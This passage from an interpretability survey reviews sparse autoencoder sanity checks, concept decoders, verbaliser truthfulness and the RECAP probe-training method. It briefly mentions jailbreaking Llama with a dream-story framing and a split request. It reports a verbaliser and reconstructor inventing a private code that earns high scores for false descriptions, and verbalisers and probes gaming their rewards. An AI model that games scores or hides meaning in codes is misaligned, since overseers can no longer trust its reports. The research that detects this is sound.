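They also deleted the map's two dimensions, which lowered Llama's accuracy on the sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. Llama can evidently do the sums without these two dimensions. Jiang's result is a reason to conclude no more than that, because the carry could also be stored elsewhere, and *Parasite Features* acknowledges that it might exist in a nonlinear form.

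Aleksandar Makelov and others described a related illusion in 2024, in which a swap works through a direction that is normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that using such a direction isn't necessarily a fault. That reply doesn't apply to gender and verbs, because the model uses the number direction all the time.

### Features of a network that has learned nothing

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation *x* as a sum of a few features from a long list:

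*x* ≈ Σ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

Each feature has a direction *d*ⱼ, and nearly all the amounts *z*ⱼ are zero. The autoencoder computes the amounts from the activation *x* with one matrix multiplication and a rule that sets small values to zero. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error between *x* and the sum Σ*z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ, plus a penalty, λΣ|*z*ⱼ|, that keeps most features inactive. There can be far more features than entries in the activation, for instance 73,728 features for 2,304 entries. Researchers hope that the target model itself uses these directions.

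Heap and colleagues cast doubt on this hope when they got similar scores for trained and random networks. They compared trained Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with several random versions of each. For one version, they redrew every weight at random, keeping the same average and spread. Another was the model before training. In a separate control, they gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, so that no feature could respond to a word consistently.

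A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and then took the fuzzing test, which uses marked words. For the largest model, the score curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control scored close to chance. Detection gave similar results, which is reassuring because Chen found a flaw in a public set of fuzzing tests. The smallest models did show a gap between the trained and random versions, and earlier work on one-layer models had found that the scores separated the two quite well.

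For example, one feature from an untrained model has a label that begins "Nouns denoting people who train others", but it responded to the word "trainers" whatever the word meant. The texts on which it was most active concerned tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In random models, it was concentrated on one or a few words at every layer. In trained models, it spread out in later layers, and some features were active on many different words and still matched their labels. Only the trained models had such features, but this difference didn't appear in the average scores.

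Heap and colleagues object to relying on average scores alone, but they don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They add that an autoencoder may be faithful to a random network, since such a network still preserves information about its input.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the target model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of which were among the most common, while the fourth recovered 43%.

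In an experiment on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, the features started at random directions and could move only a little during training. Their labels were 88% accurate, compared with 90% for a normal autoencoder's, and using them to edit the model's factual answers worked at least as well.

This is less damaging to autoencoders than it sounds. "A little" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, and since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a feature could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start. Two random directions in a space this large have a similarity of about 0.02, so the features could still change a lot during training. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, one type of autoencoder accounted for 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and the editing score of another fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Trained features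 did better than random ones, though by less than one would like. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how people evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict against the method.

### Whether simplicity helps people find the mistake

Someone who prefers simple tools can accept all of this and still argue that when a simple tool misleads people, they can find where it went wrong and identify the assumption responsible, which they usually can't do with a verbaliser.

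The evidence mostly supports the defence. Guided backpropagation's problem seems to come from its altered rule for ReLUs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method it tested without such alterations responded to randomised weights. Single-direction deletion assumes that a model stores a property in only one place. Jiang could use two numbers to describe the problem and train one more probe to test for it.

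Jiang also traced a subtler error to a single division. Researchers often rescale activations before training a probe so that every entry varies equally. To return to the original scale, they divide each of the probe's weights by the spread of its entry, which gives the most weight to entries that barely vary. In one pretrained model, the resulting direction contained no more of the activations' variation than a random direction did, so deleting it could have had almost no effect, whatever the model was using.

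Linear maps could be inspected in the same way. *Parasite Features* moved activations to every point of the plane formed by a map's two entries and recorded the output. For gender and for the carry, the inputs divided along one diagonal and the outputs changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, each input already lay in the region that produced its own output.

Sparse autoencoders fit the defence less well. They rely on the assumption that activations are sums of a few features, which a random network might also satisfy. If the numbers for a word are a sparse sum *Dz*, multiplying them by a random matrix *W* gives (*WD*)*z*, a sparse sum of the same features in new directions. Random networks may also create such structure where there was little before. Heap and colleagues found some evidence for both explanations in small experiments and left the question open, although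 they knew every step of the autoencoder and every weight of the network.

Researchers also found most of these errors by scrambling a network, retraining a probe or testing a rule they knew to be absurd, rather than by reading the tool's steps. Similar controls work on opaque tools. For example, researchers can run an activation oracle without activations even if they don't understand the oracle. Simplicity mainly helped afterwards, when researchers wanted to know why a tool had failed a control. It may even have delayed the controls, if people trusted familiar arithmetic more than they should have. Adebayo and colleagues published their test four years after guided backpropagation was introduced, and by then other researchers had built guided backpropagation into a method for detecting shadows in ultrasound scans.

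It is also easier to name an assumption than to check whether it holds. A linear map can mislead when it joins two directions that the model keeps causally separate. *Parasite Features* offers two informal signs that directions are separate, but no general definition of "separate" for a neural network. The first sign is that the concepts are unrelated, as gender and verb number are in English. The second is that moving along one direction leaves the effect of the other unchanged. The first sign doesn't help with a carry and a tens digit, because they are related in every sum.

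## Can a tool be built so that its own contribution is visible?

When a linear probe makes a mistake, people can usually find out why, but a probe can only answer the question it was trained for. A verbaliser can take almost any question, and nobody can tell which parts of its answer it made up. Some researchers have tried to combine these advantages by putting a simple, inspectable step inside a verbaliser. Others train the target model itself so that a simple probe can check what a verbaliser writes.

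### A list of concepts between the activation and the answer

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) splits a verbaliser into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each activation into a short list of concepts, and the decoder, a language model, uses the list to answer a question. The encoder isn't given the question, so it can't tailor the list to a particular answer. The decoder receives only the list and the question, so everything in its answer comes from those or from its own knowledge.

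The encoder is about as simple as a linear probe. For Llama 3.1 8B it has 32,768 concepts, each with its own row of weights in a matrix *W*, and it computes

list = TopK(*Wh* + *b*)

where TopK keeps the 16 largest totals and sets the rest to zero. A second matrix converts the result into a form that the decoder can take in place of a word.

The encoder and decoder first train together on unlabeled web text, in 48-token passages. Llama processes the first 32 tokens, the encoder turns the activations for the middle 16 into concepts, and the decoder uses these to predict the last 16. (In one run, nearly a third of the concepts became inactive, until the researchers added a term that pushes inactive concepts towards activations they almost match.) The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama has assumed about a user, such as whether the user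 is married.

As a test of whether people can understand the concepts, language models labelled 400 of them and a simulator scored the labels. Scores rose with more training and levelled off at around 100 million tokens. Below 36 million training tokens, the concepts scored better than the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the same text, but with more training, autoencoders that kept 50 features active overtook them. Autoencoders trained to preserve Llama's output instead of its activations also levelled off, so the plateau probably comes from training on predictions.

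Using the list reduces performance only slightly on questions about users. For gender and age, which the researchers had kept out of the decoder's training, the decoder did about as well with the list as a verbaliser that received whole activations. It did poorly when they replaced the encoder with a ready-made sparse autoencoder, so the encoder and decoder apparently need to be trained together.

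Results on harder tasks were mixed. In one task, the researchers tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions by asking it to complete a story about a dream. When asked what Llama was thinking about, the decoder mentioned the harmful subject 50% of the time. Every other method, including asking Llama itself with the transcript provided, stayed below 30%. With another trick, which splits the request into three words, bypassing the list more than tripled the decoder's success, so the activations evidently held information that the list left out.

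The best evidence that the list carries information from the activations comes from a test with the message "Hi." The researchers added a direction for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans, to Llama's activations. The decoder named the concept much more often than Llama or the comparison verbaliser did. Text inversion can't explain this, because "Hi." has nothing to do with oceans.

### What the list leaves hidden

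Suppose the decoder answers "Egypt" when asked where Ahmed Hassan comes from, but the list contains only "Arabic names". A reader can then see that the decoder supplied the country, which they couldn't check with an ordinary verbaliser.

But this works only if the labels describe the information the decoder gets from the concepts. In one example from Huang and colleagues, Llama has been told that the user has "male-pattern genetic predispositions". Two of the concepts they list as relevant have labels about the names Jeff and Luis. Perhaps the decoder infers "male" from male names, or perhaps these concepts represent men in general and the labels are too narrow. The decoder has 8 billion parameters, so nobody can find out which by following its steps, though someone could delete the two concepts and ask the decoder again.

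The list is also less restrictive than it looks. Choosing 16 concepts out of 32,768 can carry about 196 bits, not counting the amounts, while identifying one token from Llama's vocabulary takes only about 17 bits. The decoder could therefore still reconstruct the text and answer from it. Since every token has its own list, a 16-token message can involve up to 256 active concepts, which is a lot for a person to check.

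Huang and colleagues used the list to check a surprising answer from the decoder. Llama had refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When they asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, its answer mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned "legal or formal contexts", but the same label also mentioned full stops and references to future events.

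This seems like weak support. Most of the requests were about crimes, so the topic alone could activate a concept for legal matters, whatever Llama's reason for refusing. The result would be stronger evidence if the concept were rarely active when Llama discusses crime without refusing. If it were active in 90% of those cases, finding it in 96% of refusals would hardly count as evidence. The researchers concede that it is difficult to test directly why Llama refused a request.

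A second audit is more convincing. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such cases. Date-related concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. Earlier work had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error, and that intervention involved neither the encoder nor the decoder.

Steinhardt (2025), in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, defends designs of this kind by arguing that sparse features are useful because people can inspect them, not because networks are built from them. If a person took the decoder's place in training, the encoder would have to learn concepts that people can use. Because the decoder is a language model, the encoder learns concepts that a language model can use, which may differ from what a person reads in the labels. Steinhardt suggests adding a reward for how well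 people do with the tool's answers.

### Rewarding true claims and measuring confidence

A more direct approach is to keep the verbaliser whole and train it to make fewer false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a language model as a judge to reward claims it could verify from the text and penalise those it could show to be false. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which the judge did not penalise. Using it for only the last 50 of 550 rounds made the claims substantially more accurate without that problem, although the verbaliser became less likely to mention concepts injected into the activations.

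The judge can verify that a text mentions Lyon, but not that the model is planning to mention a platform number. So the training improves the claims that a reader could already check, and nobody knows whether it also improves the claims that a reader can't.

Verbalisers' descriptions contain information that an ordinary reader of the text misses. Qwen3 8B identified an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of four to eight activations than from the essay itself, and the same was true of an author's age and the period of a book. But the verbaliser is also a version of Qwen, with additional training. It may have worked out the native language from details in the activations, and we couldn't tell from its description whether the target model had worked it out too.

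A verbaliser could at least indicate when it is guessing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* compares ways to get this information from four oracles, using models that hide one of 20 secret words. The figures in the middle column are the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 50% is useless:

| Source of the confidence | Right answer ranked higher | What it requires |
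|---|---|---|
| A number that the oracle writes | 40–53% | Nothing extra |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 72–89% | 20 runs |
| The oracle's probabilities for each possible word | 92–96% | A list of possible answers |

One oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Scoring the 20 candidates also raised the accuracy of the answers, from 41% to 65% for the Qwen3 8B oracle, because generic words such as "secret" could no longer be chosen. The oracles evidently contained more information than their written answers showed. However, someone looking for an unknown hidden aim has no list of candidates to score. Jakkli and colleagues have proposed training oracles to be calibrated, but this work does not attempt it.

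### Passing the reconstruction test without being right

Dingeto argues that training the verbaliser differently won't be enough. The argument starts from the audit of a public natural language autoencoder, in which only about 2% of specific claims had a detectable effect on the reconstruction. To find out what the score did depend on, Dingeto altered whole descriptions:

| Change to the description | Share of the score that remained |
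|---|---|
| Paraphrasing it | 89% |
| Masking words like "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Shuffling the words | 37% |
| Masking the content words | 4% |

The score depended on the gist. New probes on the same activations could recover few of the specific facts, which suggests most of them weren't accessible there and that the verbaliser had filled them in. The audit was easy to get wrong. The first language model asked to change one claim at a time often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made the claims' effect look about seven times larger.

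Dingeto found a different problem in a sandbox of short artificial stories. Each story has a name, a place and an object, then a fixed sentence where the researcher records the activation, and only afterwards an activity and an ending. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The autoencoder's description scored 0.94 out of 1, although it placed her at a market with a mirror and had her go on to paint.

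Of these words, only "Mia" was a true detail, and changing it lowered the score by 0.01. Changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered it by 0.10 to 0.14. "Paint" can't be a report of the activity in the story, because the story hadn't reached that point and the activities were random. The verbaliser and reconstructor were using these words as a private code. With a reconstructor that had never trained with this verbaliser, the share of coded claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

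Attempts to repair the verbaliser failed. When Dingeto rewarded it for claims that affected the reconstruction, it raised its reward by merging and rearranging sentences, but no more of its claims affected the reconstruction than before. Choosing the most truthful of five descriptions reduced false claims only from 75% to 69%.

### Training the target model

Dingeto's alternative, called RECAP, adds linear probes to the target model while it trains. The probes have to predict designated facts, such as the place and the object, from the activation at one layer. Ordinary probing changes only the probe, but here training changes the target model too, by minimising

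*L* = *L*_text + *w* · *L*_probes

where *L*_text is the usual loss for predicting the next word, *L*_probes is the probes' loss and *w* sets their influence. The model learns to keep the designated facts where a weighted sum can find them.

These probes and the model could also adapt to each other during training, so Dingeto never used them for measurement and trained new ones after the model was finished. The new probes read the designated facts perfectly in all five sandbox runs. The original probes failed, as they should, on details that the story hadn't reached yet. The text loss rose by 0.001 nats, so the model typically gave the right next word about 0.1% less probability.

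New autoencoders trained on these models described the designated facts truthfully nearly every time, and the codes disappeared. The description of Mia's story now had her in the forest with a compass, and changing any of the three details lowered the score by about 0.33. The description still included a made-up ending, but changing that ending did not affect the score.

Dingeto then built a simple monitor. If a new probe is more than 90% confident and disagrees with a claim in the description, the monitor flags the claim. If the probe is less confident, the monitor gives no verdict. These are the results for 1,200 claims about facts the model had already processed:

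| Target model | False claims | Flagged | Claims with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 733 | 27 | 37% |
| RECAP | 0 | 0 | 100% |

All 27 flags were correct, but the monitor missed 706 false claims, mostly because the activation no longer held the facts clearly enough for a probe to read them reliably. The rise in coverage from 37% to 100% was seen in one type of story and one training run. For details later in the story, the monitor rightly gave no verdict for either model, and most of the claims about those details were still false.

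On a small real model, Pythia with 160 million parameters, the designated facts were whether each of 64 common words had appeared recently. New probes read these facts with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP, and the model's loss rose by about 0.01 nats. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. In one earlier run with 512 words, the training probes had reduced their own loss by always predicting "absent", and only the new probes revealed this.

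The verbaliser improved less. It was right about 44% of the words it mentioned, compared with 6% for the ordinary model. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed the gap between what it wrote and what a probe could detect. For designated facts, then, the probe gives a more reliable answer than the description.

The probe still worked when Dingeto tried to cheat the reconstruction score by replacing a true word in a description with whichever false word hurt the score least. Choosing the false word this way removed about 87% of the usual penalty. The probe distinguished true words from these false ones with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 for a probe on the ordinary model. RECAP gave no advantage on words that nobody had designated.

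### Whether it is still the same model

Someone who wants to explain an existing model can object that RECAP explains a different one. Dingeto comes closest to answering this by reporting that RECAP increases text loss only slightly, but two models can predict text equally well and work differently inside. Dingeto accepts that RECAP can't be added to a frozen model, so RECAP can't help someone studying a finished model. If a developer trains with RECAP and releases the result, though, the readable model is the one that needs explaining.

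Such a developer would have to keep using the probes as training continued. When Dingeto continued training Pythia without them, most of the improvement disappeared within 250 steps. Using them at every tenth step preserved much of it.

A more serious objection, which Dingeto also raises, is that RECAP ensures that the model stores a fact, but not that the model uses it. Replacing the stored facts barely changed Pythia's behaviour. The model may keep an extra copy for the probes, much like the added gender neuron with no outgoing connections. Training the probes also requires correct answers, which are easy to get for words in a text but unavailable for a model's hidden aims.

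| | Predictive Concept Decoder | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| What people can see | Which concepts reach the decoder | Whether the activation holds the designated facts |
| What it costs | Some information never reaches the decoder | Training the target model, a slightly higher text loss, and upkeep |
| What remains in doubt | What the concepts mean to the decoder, and what it adds | Whether the model uses the facts, and everything nobody designated |

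A concept list inside the target model would deal with part of the doubt about use. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model that the company Guide Labs built this way. Just before the output, the model's activation has to be a sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder. The last step is linear, so the score for a possible next word *y* splits exactly:

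score(*y*) = *h*_known · *W*ᵧ + *h*_unknown · *W*ᵧ + *h*_rest · *W*ᵧ

Anyone can see how much a known concept contributed to a word, and changing the concept changes the output. Madsen and colleagues report average benchmark results within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They also found that the performance penalty from using concepts didn't grow with scale. This is closer to what Rudin asked for than anything previously available at this size, though the layers that decide how much of each concept to use are as opaque as in any other language model.

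The labels remain a problem even here. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, note that models with concept layers often suffer from leakage, where a concept carries information that its label doesn't describe. For example, the exact value of a "railways" concept might also encode whether the text is in French. They penalised concepts for carrying more information about the input than the task requires, which improved accuracy in six types of model. But if the task requires knowing whether the text is in French, the penalty doesn't stop "railways" from carrying that information.
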